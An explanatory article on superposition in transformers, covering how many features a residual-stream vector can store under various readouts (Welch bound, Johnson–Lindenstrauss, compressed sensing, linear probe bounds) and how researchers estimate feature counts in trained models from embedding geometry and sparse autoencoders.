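# How many features a transformer can store, and how many it can process

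## What does it mean to store a feature, and what does it mean to process one?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. In between, it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each piece of the input and changes those vectors step by step. Researchers have found that these vectors encode many properties of the text at once, such as its language, its tone or whether it mentions a dog, and they call these properties features. A vector can store more features than it has numbers, and geometry partly determines how many more. It is a separate and harder question how many of those features the rest of the network can use.

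### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix, gives each token its starting vector. The length of that vector is the network's width, d. Small models have a width of a few hundred, and the largest have tens of thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and feed-forward, and each sublayer adds its output to the vector it started from:

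vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and anything one layer passes to a later one must go through it. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

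Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then copies a weighted mix of information from those positions into the current token's vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that one pair of weight matrices determines which positions a head copies from, and a separate pair determines what it copies. A head works in a small space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can copy only a small part of the information in a wide vector.

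The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately, so it doesn't move information between positions. Attention heads, by contrast, draw on the current position and all earlier ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out this division formally. Each neuron in the feed-forward sublayer takes a weighted sum of the d numbers in the vector, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result scales a fixed vector, and the sublayer adds the scaled vector to the residual stream.

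These weights are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. In a transformer of width d, a feed-forward sublayer typically has about 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights. That makes roughly 8d² parameters, or 134 million at a width of 4,096.

With these proportions, the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Halfway through a 50-layer network, 25 layers of 4d neurons each have written to a vector of d dimensions. That is 100 neurons per dimension, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and the remaining layers will add another 100. If every neuron needed its own dimension, there would be no room for most of their outputs.

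### Features, directions and interference

The word "feature" has no settled definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the broadest definition, in which a feature is any function that assigns a number to a text, for example 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if it is not. Features in this sense exist whether or not any model represents them. This definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it is too broad for listing a model's features because it also counts functions such as whether a text is "about dogs or about tax law".

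Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered that definition and two narrower ones in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which introduced the account that most later work builds on. A feature could be a property that people can understand, or one to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last definition but did not commit to it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes a criterion based on economy of description. If features combine richly enough, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use twice as many features for some input. That would give a reason to count "dog" and "tax law" as features, rather than mixtures of the two.

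Most of the theory then assumes linear representation. Each feature has a direction, a vector of length d, and the network's vector is the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by that feature's value. With m features, values z₁ to zₘ and directions a₁ to aₘ, this is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Word embeddings gave an early hint of this linear structure, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". A feature can be a complicated function of the text, because only the step from feature values to the vector has to be linear.

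To use a feature, the network has to get its value back out of h. The procedure for doing so is a readout. The simplest readout multiplies h by a probe vector bᵢ, number by number, and adds up the results, which is also what a neuron does before its nonlinearity. Writing ⟨b, a⟩ for that product, the readout of feature i gives

zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other features j

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference, the amount that other active features add to or subtract from the reading of feature i. The interference can be zero if the number of features, m, is no greater than the number of dimensions, d, because all the directions can then be at right angles. If m exceeds d, some directions must overlap.

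Superposition means storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that requires both that the directions overlap and that some readout still recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Overlap alone is not enough, because any number of directions can be drawn in a plane. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is not enough either, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. If two features lie on two perpendicular axes and both are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both features, but their directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere with each other.

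Superposition is practical because features are sparse. Of the m features that a network might represent, only a small number k are active on a given text, and inactive features cause no interference. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect by training small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rarely the features were active. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when features were usually active, but as the features became rarer, it began to keep more than five, in overlapping directions. As their paper acknowledges, interpretability researchers had already speculated about superposition, and the mathematics of compressed sensing had long dealt with recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

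These features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks on data about which of 10,000 common words appear together in passages of text, and found that some of the interference helped. "December" and "Christmas" had partly overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped the network read the other correctly. Treating all interference as error is therefore a simplification, though it makes the mechanism easier to see.

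### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, in which a network stores two features in a single number. The features, f₁ and f₂, are independent, and each is active (value 1) with probability p and otherwise 0. The network represents f₁ with the direction +1 and f₂ with the direction −1, so the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂.

One way to read f₁ and f₂ back from h is to use two ReLUs with a threshold at zero, where ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂. Another is to use the best linear estimate, which for f₁ is p + h/2, because h has variance 2p(1 − p) and its covariance with f₁ is p(1 − p). With p = 1%, the four possible inputs give the following results.

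| f₁, f₂ | How often | Stored number h | Thresholded readout of f₁, f₂ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 98.01% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99% | +1 | 1, 0 | 0.51 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.49 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) | 0.01 |

The thresholded readout fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs here. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% here, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

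The linear readout does not improve as the features become rarer. The squared correlation between f₁ and h is [p(1 − p)]² divided by p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p), which is one half for every value of p. This is because, as the table shows, the linear estimate of f₁ falls to −0.49 whenever f₂ is active alone, and making both features rarer shrinks the signal and this error together. A researcher who tested the vector with a linear probe could conclude that the network had half lost both features, even though one ReLU per feature recovers them almost perfectly.

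Superposition must also have a lower error than storing f₁ exactly and giving up on f₂. If the network gives up on f₂ and always guesses that it is absent, the expected squared error is p, compared with 2p² for the shared number, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. Guessing the average value of f₂ works slightly better than guessing that it is absent, and sharing improves on that only when p is below one third. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem, varying how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered. Depending on the setting, the trained network dropped the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored both in the +1 and −1 arrangement, with abrupt switches between these outcomes.

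The same example shows that reading features is different from combining them. A later layer can compute without error whether exactly one of the two features is active, because the answer is the absolute value of h, which takes two ReLU neurons. But no readout can determine whether both are active, because h is 0 both in that case and when neither is active. This is true even though each feature on its own is about 99% recoverable.

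### Three things called capacity

In the literature, "capacity" can refer to at least three different limits, and a high limit of one kind does not guarantee a high limit of another. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" involves all three. While the network processes it, the vector at the last token may carry the feature "this is about the Eiffel Tower". That feature exists in the activations for one forward pass, and the relevant limit is how many features a vector of width d can hold so that a given readout can tell them apart. The link between the tower and Paris is a fact stored in the weights, where it remains whatever the input, and researchers measure this kind of storage in bits per parameter. To get from the tower to Paris, or from Paris to the French head of state, the network has to compute a function, which requires neurons, attention heads and successive layers.

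Even the limits on activations and functions come in several versions. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that papers discuss as capacity, none of them about facts in weights. Several seem contradictory because they count different things. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width needed to recover any k active features grows roughly with k² in one result and roughly with k in another. With 50 active features, k² is 2,500 and k is 50. Both results are correct, but the k² result applies when a single linear map has to read every feature, and the k result applies when the readout may search for the sparsest set of features that would explain the vector. Garg and colleagues, who proved the k² result, conclude that storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly are separate hypotheses, although earlier work had often treated them as one.

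The gap between storing and computing features is wider. The number of features a layer can represent may grow exponentially with its width. But for certain families of logical functions, the number of new outputs that a network of fixed depth and precision can compute grows no faster than about the square of the width. These bounds don't conflict either, because the first is on how many values can be recovered from a vector, and the second is on how many outputs the parameters can be set to compute.

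Alexander Guha of Arizona State University put the resulting question in its present form in June 2026. His paper *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into the vector spaces of dozens of open models, and for many of them the estimate is in the millions or higher. He calls this number representational capacity. It is an upper bound on the number of directions and does not guarantee that a readout could separate many features active together. Guha also cautions that room for that many directions does not mean that a model has learned that many features, or that its depth, attention heads and feed-forward width could use them effectively. He therefore distinguishes representational capacity from computational capacity, the number of features that the network's "depth, width, and attention budget" can effectively process.

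On this view, a model might run out of layers, neurons or heads long before it runs out of directions, though Guha does not claim that this happens. He writes that the gap between the directions that can exist and those that an architecture can learn and process "remains unquantified". Few measurements exist even for storage. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no reported count, for the trained networks they covered, of how many features per dimension a stated readout can recover from a stated list. Guha says the most compelling open question is whether capacity predicts "what a model can learn, not just what it can store".

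## How many features can one layer hold in principle?

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d. How many of these a readout can use depends on the combined interference from features that are active at once.

### Almost perpendicular directions

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calls two directions ε-almost orthogonal if their overlap lies between −ε and ε. An ε of 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees.

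Random choice is enough to produce large sets of such directions. Flip a coin for every entry of every vector, and write +1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. Each vector then has length 1. The inner product of two of them is an average of d random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is only 1/√d. The probability that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). With m vectors there are about m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is at most m²·exp(−dε²/2). If that is below 1, some outcome of the coin flips has no such pair at all. This holds for any m up to

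exp(dε²/4)

The number of directions this formula guarantees depends heavily on the tolerance ε. At a width of 4,096, which Meta's LLaMA-2 7B uses, it guarantees about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2. At a width of 768 and ε = 0.1, it guarantees only six, although 768 exactly perpendicular directions exist. Luisto likewise criticizes the standard theorems for giving poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. Guha's counts for real models come from an adjusted formula of this kind.

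The best-known of these theorems is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which extends the argument from perpendicular directions to arbitrary points. For any m points in a space of any dimension, there is a linear map into order log(m)/ε² dimensions that preserves all the distances between them to within a factor of 1 + ε. The proof again uses randomness. A random linear map is very unlikely to change the length of any one vector by much, and the probability that it does falls exponentially with the number of dimensions it maps into, so a modest number is enough to preserve all of the roughly m²/2 distances at once. If the points are m perpendicular unit vectors and the origin, preserving the distances also nearly preserves the right angles.

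For arbitrary points, this number of dimensions is close to the best possible. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for nearly every ε of interest, some sets of points need this many dimensions even if the map is nonlinear. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled the remaining cases with a proof built on a construction from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact order is log(2 + ε²m)/ε², unless the points already fit into fewer dimensions. Perpendicular vectors are an easier case. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) points out that when ε is small, error-correcting codes can pack them into fewer dimensions than random directions need.

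### The smallest possible overlap

The Welch bound, from 1974, limits the packing from the other side. If m directions share d dimensions and m is larger than d, at least one pair has an overlap of size

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

or more. According to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009), Welch wanted to know how far signals that share a communications channel must interfere.

The proof starts by putting all the overlaps into an m × m table. Every diagonal entry is 1, because each direction overlaps fully with itself, so the table's eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in a d-dimensional space. The squares of d numbers that add up to m must total at least m²/d, and for this table the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal entries contribute m to that sum, so the squares of the other m(m − 1) entries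 total at least m²/d − m. The largest of these squares is at least their average.

For m much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d, or 0.0156 at a width of 4,096, and adding more features hardly changes it. Welch's higher-order bounds, given in *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021), keep growing with m, but slowly. For a trillion directions at this width, the strongest of them gives 0.021, while the coin-flip argument guarantees that some set of directions has no overlap larger than 0.16. The smallest achievable maximum overlap lies between these two values.

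A network can also read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it, but *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the Welch bound still applies. The matrix of each probe's response to each feature still has rank at most d, and the same inequality follows if each probe responds to its own feature with strength 1. (Without that condition, a network could shrink the interference by shrinking the probes, but the signal would shrink too.) The paper also reports that random directions, read with the best linear probes, came within 0.05% of the smallest possible mean squared interference in all seven configurations tested. Low average interference is therefore not evidence that the features are specially arranged. The largest overlaps between random directions are still larger than those between ideal ones, which matters when strongly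 overlapping features are active together.

### When several features are active at once

Suppose no overlap exceeds ε and k features are active, each with a value between −1 and 1. In the worst case, all the interference on one reading has the same sign and adds up to as much as kε. If the directions are random and the set of active features is unrelated to them, the signs are mixed and the interference mostly cancels. Each contribution has a typical size of 1/√d, and k of them add up to about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this figure.

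Typical and worst-case interference can differ greatly. With a million random directions at a width of 4,096 and 50 features active, the typical interference on a reading is about 0.11, compared with a signal of 1 from an active feature. But for any given feature, if the 50 active features are the ones that overlap with it most strongly in the positive direction, their combined interference is about 3.2, and the feature would read as strongly present when it is absent.

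Even perfect pairwise spacing doesn't prevent this sort of failure. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that represents red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2, which in size equals the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions, so no arrangement separates them better. If only red is active, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU on each reading recovers the input exactly. If red and green are both active, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLUs still show which two colours are present. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, as it is when nothing is active, so no readout can tell these two inputs apart.

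Unequal mixtures can collide in the same way. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane because they differ by the same amount in all three colours. The ambiguity disappears only if we limit how many colours can be active. If at most two are active and no values are negative, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture.

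Two inputs map to the same vector if the difference between their feature lists maps to the zero vector. If each input has at most k active features, the difference involves at most 2k features. Guaranteeing recovery therefore requires a condition on every group of 2k directions. A condition on pairs of directions is enough only if the overlaps are very small.

### A search or a fixed set of probes

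Compressed sensing, a theory that Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho developed in 2006, provides such a condition. Its readout is a search. Out of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed vector, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours lists with few active features. With suitable directions, this search returns exactly the right values for every input with at most k active features, and the width it needs is only of order

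k log(m/k)

Randomly chosen directions work with high probability. Any sum of up to 2k directions must have roughly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. For any one group of 2k directions, the probability that a random choice fails this requirement falls exponentially with the width d. There are roughly (m/k)^(2k) groups, and the logarithm of that number is of order k log(m/k), so a width of that order is enough for every group to meet the requirement at once with high probability.

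A single neuron can't run this search. Several layers might, because, as Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, a transformer can in principle carry out iterative algorithms that approximate it. But the next layer starts by taking fixed weighted sums of the vector, so Garg, Kleinberg and Peng asked what happens if the readout has to be linear. Their readout has one fixed probe per feature, and each reading must be within a tolerated error ε of the true value for every input with at most k active features. They proved that a width of order k² log m is sufficient and that order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary.

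The sufficient width comes from using the coin-flip directions, with each feature's own direction as its probe. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can't produce an error above ε, whatever their signs. Keeping overlaps that small takes a width of order k² log(m)/ε². Random overlaps shrink only with the square root of the width, so making them k times smaller takes k² times the width.

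The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every possible choice of directions and probes. Comparing the feature directions with one another doesn't work. Garg and colleagues give an example in which any two feature directions overlap by about 0.9 and the readout still succeeds. Their construction starts with nearly perpendicular directions, then adds three times one shared vector to every feature direction and three times a different shared vector to every probe. The two shared vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else, so they barely affect the readings, although the construction needs a width larger by a constant factor. Pairwise separation between feature directions is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for reading features.

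The proof therefore works with the m × m table of responses of each probe to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. Two features form a bad pair if the probe for one responds to the other by more than ε/k in absolute value. If some probe responded this strongly to 2k other features, at least k of those responses would have the same sign, and an input that activated those k features would cause an error above ε. The remaining step is to show that if the width is too small, some probe must respond this strongly to 2k other features.

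The first ingredient is a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003. The identity matrix has full rank, and Alon showed that a matrix close to it must still have high rank. If an n × n matrix has ones on its diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than μ in absolute value, its rank is at least of order log(n)/(μ² log(1/μ)). Applied to the whole table, the theorem shows only that a small width forces at least one bad pair. Garg and colleagues therefore apply it to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. The part of the table for each group also has rank at most d, so if d is too small, every group of that size contains a bad pair.

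The second ingredient is Turán's theorem, which concerns graphs, or sets of points joined by lines. In the graph used here, each feature is a point and a line joins each bad pair. Every group of r points contains a line, so by Turán's theorem the graph must have at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines, which equals 2km for the chosen r. Each line stands for at least one excessive response by one of the m probes, so some probe has at least 2k excessive responses, which completes the proof. The remaining gap of about log k between the necessary and the sufficient width comes from the factor log(1/μ) in Alon's theorem, which reflects the same uncertainty about how tightly nearly perpendicular directions can pack.

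Adding a neuron's bias and activation function to the readout barely changes the result. Suppose that each feature is either on or off, and that a neuron's output is positive exactly when its feature is on. An increasing activation function preserves the order of its inputs, so the weighted sum must be higher whenever the feature is on than whenever it is off. A threshold on that sum would therefore detect the feature. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) also applies to thresholds when k is below √m.

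This is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where ReLUs did far better than any linear estimate. Those scores were averages over inputs, while the theorem requires success on every allowed input, and the ReLUs failed on one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculated the exact limit for directions whose overlaps all have the same size, the most even arrangement possible. When m is much larger than d, ReLUs with the best choice of biases can identify every set of up to about √d/2 active features. At a width of 4,096, that is about 32 active features.

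The next table compares these results for a million features with 50 active at once. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out the constants in front of the formulas. The last row, for typical inputs, uses a result by Vompa that comes up later.

| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Order of the width | m = 1,000,000, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a sparse explanation | Every input | k log(m/k) is sufficient | about 500 |
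| One fixed linear readout | Every input | k² log m is sufficient | about 35,000 |
| One fixed linear readout | Every input | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary | about 6,300 |
| One fixed linear readout | Most inputs, with random directions | k log m is sufficient | about 700 |

The missing constants can be large. With a tolerated error of 1/2, the proof for the coin-flip construction applies to this example only at widths of about 550,000 or more. The table is therefore better for comparing readouts than for predicting how many features a particular model can hold.

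### Why typical inputs are easier

A width of 4,096 is several times larger than the figure for the search, but far below the width sufficient to guarantee that a linear readout never fails. Linear readouts of a million features may still be useful at this width, because the guarantee has to cover all of the roughly 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features from a million. A readout could fail on a huge number of these sets and still succeed on nearly every input that occurs in practice.

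Vompa's theorem makes this precise by fixing the set of active features first and then choosing the directions at random. For any fixed set of k features, all m readings are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the vector contains no other noise and the width is at least

(2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions needed now grows linearly with k. The formula, which is conservative, gives about 7,600 dimensions for a million features with 50 active, an error tolerance of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure. Vompa also derived an estimate that treats the interference as normally distributed, and compared it with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. The estimated and actual failure rates converged as failures became rare.

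Li and colleagues give an exact formula for the readings when the directions have normally distributed entries and a random set of features is active, each with value 1. Readings of inactive features scatter around 0 and readings of active ones around 1, both with a spread of about √(k/d). In the example with a width of 4,096, the spread is 0.11, so a threshold of 1/2 is about 4.5 times the spread from both 0 and 1. An inactive feature's reading crosses the threshold about three times in a million, so the nearly one million inactive features produce about three false alarms per input.

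Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes most of the errors, because inactive features far outnumber active ones. The formula then predicts about 0.03 false alarms and 0.01 missed features per input, so the readout gets all million features right on about 96% of random inputs, at a width too small for the guarantee that covers every input. Li and colleagues derived their formula to find the width needed to compute logical gates, rather than to read features.

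These calculations choose the directions at random, but a trained network uses the same directions for every input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fix the directions, require them to be evenly spread with small overlaps, and let only the active features vary at random. A ReLU readout with suitable biases then finds the active features with high probability for k up to order d/log m, compared with order √d when it has to succeed on every set of active features.

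A more serious objection is that the active features in real text are not a random set. If features that tend to occur together have overlapping directions, their interference no longer averages out across inputs. The interference may be helpful, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, or the unlucky combinations described by the worst-case theorems may occur much more often than they would by chance. We can't tell which will happen from a theorem about random inputs, because that depends on which features occur together and which directions training has given them.

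Noise from other sources also uses up part of the margin. In Vompa's theorem, interference and noise have to fit within the same total error, and the noise each coordinate can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log m) as features are added.

### Precision

All these limits come from requiring a particular kind of readout or tolerance to error. Without such a requirement, a single real number can hold any number of on-off features. The first feature gets the value 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and the stored number is the sum of the values of the active features. This is a linear representation in one dimension, and for every possible combination of features, the binary digits of the sum show exactly which ones are active. However, an error of 0.01 in the sum is enough to corrupt the seventh digit and everything after it.

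Finite precision limits how many inputs a vector can distinguish. Shi and colleagues state the limit for coordinates that lie between −R and R and whose distinguishable values are at least δ apart (δ is now a spacing, not a probability). Each coordinate then has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values, so a vector of d coordinates can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ inputs and carry at most d·log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits, whatever the readout.

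With 16 bits per coordinate, a vector of width 4,096 holds at most 65,536 bits, so it cannot represent every combination of a million on-off features, which would take a million bits. Sparse combinations need far fewer bits, about 780 to specify which 50 of the million features are active. In principle, 65,536 bits are enough to specify a set of about 7,700 active features. But with that many active at once in random directions, the typical interference on a linear reading would be about 1.4 times the signal from an active feature.

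## How many features do trained models hold?

Researchers have estimated how many features a trained model holds in two ways. Some measure how much the model's vectors overlap and calculate how many directions would fit at that level of overlap. Others extract features from the model's activations and count them. Both methods have produced estimates in the millions, and these estimates depend heavily on the researchers' choices.

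### Estimating the room from token embeddings

Guha takes the geometric approach. The formulas for packing directions need a tolerated overlap ε, which he estimates from the embedding matrix because it stays fixed after training and is easy to inspect. For each model, he scales the token embeddings to length 1 and computes the overlap between every pair. Most overlaps are close to zero, but the distribution has a longer tail on the positive side, which contains related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". He sets ε to the mean overlap plus two standard deviations. He calls this threshold a heuristic and intends it to separate related tokens from tokens that overlap by accident.

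The 45 models in Guha's table fall into two groups. Fourteen have an ε above 0.2, and the average overlap between their embeddings is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Most of these models are small, and nearly all use a single matrix both to embed tokens and to score them at the output. The other 31 have an ε below 0.1. Guha calculates capacities only for this second group, because for the first the formula gives meaningless values such as 2 × 10²⁰ directions. However, the shared-vector construction by Garg and colleagues shows that superposition is possible even when the average overlap is high.

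Guha converts ε into a number of directions with the standard Johnson–Lindenstrauss form, m = exp(dε²/C). For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and an ε of 0.0645, the formula gives 8 directions when C = 8, the best proven constant. He then generated 1,000 sets of random vectors for each setting, recorded the lowest maximum overlap among them, and fitted C to the results. The fitted constant, 3.03, gives 277 directions. The model has embeddings for 32,000 tokens, so he concludes that training packs directions far more tightly than chance.

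To find out what optimised vectors can achieve, he started with random ones and used gradient descent to shrink their largest overlaps. He did this for widths from 32 to 4,096 and for sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors. The standard formula fitted the results badly, with an average error of about 975%. Replacing log m with log(m/d) cut the error to about 8%. The adjusted formula is

m = d · exp(dε²/1.293)

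The change is reasonable because d perpendicular directions fit without overlap, so only directions beyond the first d have to overlap with others. Guha calculates his capacities using a version with three more fitted constants, which had an error of 5.4%. It gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, of which the token embeddings and the separate output vectors would take up about 64,000. Estimates for the other models in the group range from about 460,000 for Phi 2 to 120 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, with an outlier of 8 × 10¹⁵ for Llama 2 70B.

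### What random vectors would show

The figure of 40 million is an extrapolation to more than a thousand times the largest set of vectors that Guha optimised. Within the range of his data, the two versions of the adjusted formula nearly agree. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, they predict largest overlaps of 0.0255 and 0.0247. But at Llama 2 7B's ε, the one-constant version gives about 2.2 billion directions, 54 times as many as the other version.

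A more serious problem is that the formulas describe the largest overlap in a set of vectors, but many pairs overlap by more than ε. If the overlaps follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of pairs do, or about 12 million of the 512 million token pairs in Llama 2 7B.

Guha's paper does not apply the same threshold to random vectors, but the result is easy to calculate. Overlaps between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.0156. The mean plus two standard deviations is therefore 0.031, however many vectors there are. The largest overlap does depend on their number. Among 512 million pairs it is about six standard deviations from zero, or 0.095. (The fit to random vectors gives 0.088 for the best of 1,000 sets, which is consistent with this.)

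The next table puts both values of ε into all four formulas. The true number of vectors is 32,000 in both columns.

| Formula | Llama 2 7B embeddings, ε = 0.0645 | Random vectors, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, C = 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Standard, C = 3.03 | 277 | 4 |
| Adjusted, one constant | 2.2 billion | 90,000 |
| Adjusted, four constants | 40 million | 86,000 |

This test would also make 32,000 random vectors appear to pack thousands of times better than random vectors can. The shortfall that Guha found therefore comes from putting a typical overlap into a formula for the largest overlap, so it isn't evidence that training packs embeddings better than chance. On the measure he reports, Llama 2 7B's embeddings overlap about twice as much as random vectors do. To beat chance, their largest overlap would have to be below 0.095, which is unlikely because the vocabulary contains pairs such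 as "cat" and "Cat". Optimising vectors directly does beat chance, giving a largest overlap of about 0.025, but language models aren't trained to minimise overlaps between embeddings.

Among the 31 models with an ε below 0.1, Guha finds that wider ones tend to have a lower ε, and suggests among other explanations that large models may give up capacity for more reliable readouts. Random vectors offer a simpler explanation, because their value, 2/√d, also falls with width. All 31 models are above this value, and some of the widest are furthest above it in relative terms. Phi 2 (width 2,560) has 1.4 times the random value, and Llama 3.1 405B (width 16,384) has 3.1 times.

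The formula treats this extra overlap as extra capacity. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but their values of ε are 0.0996 and 0.0441 respectively, so their estimated capacities differ by a factor of almost 200 million. A component shared by all the embeddings could raise ε without making room for more directions. Guha warns that the absolute capacities are unreliable and recommends using them to compare models, but the comparisons are also hard to interpret if they can depend on such a component.

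The estimates aren't upper bounds either, although Guha defines capacity as an upper bound. His formula summarises the arrangements his optimiser found, and better ones exist. Kerdock codes, a classical construction from coding theory, provide about 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 0.0156. For that ε, both versions of the adjusted formula give fewer than 10,000 directions.

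It is also uncertain whether features tolerate the same overlap as token embeddings. Guha argues that they might, because every layer reads the residual stream through inner products in the same space. But he finds that in models with separate input and output matrices, a token's two vectors are largely perpendicular, and overlaps among output vectors are distributed noticeably differently from those among embeddings. He proposes directly measuring the vectors between input and output.

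### Counting with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. The training rewards reconstructions that are accurate and use few directions, in the hope that each direction will correspond to one of the model's features.

The best-known count is for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features.

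Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in that one layer. As a test, they confirmed that the model could list all the London boroughs, and then looked for a feature for each one. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more than 50% likely to include a concept if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of working features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. A model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that it could represent New York City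 by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

The number of features found therefore depends as much on the dictionary as on the model. The researcher sets the dictionary's size before training, and it can't return more features than it has entries. The quality of the fit doesn't give a natural stopping point either, because the best dictionary size kept growing with the available computation over the range that Templeton and colleagues tested. They estimated that extracting all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

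Much of the work since then has used smaller dictionaries to cover more models and layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, did the same for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for the smaller one. The millions in their title are a total over many dictionaries. The smaller model alone has about 5.5 million entries, from three dictionaries of 65,000 entries at each of its 28 layers, but a concept that persists through the layers may appear in dozens of those dictionaries.

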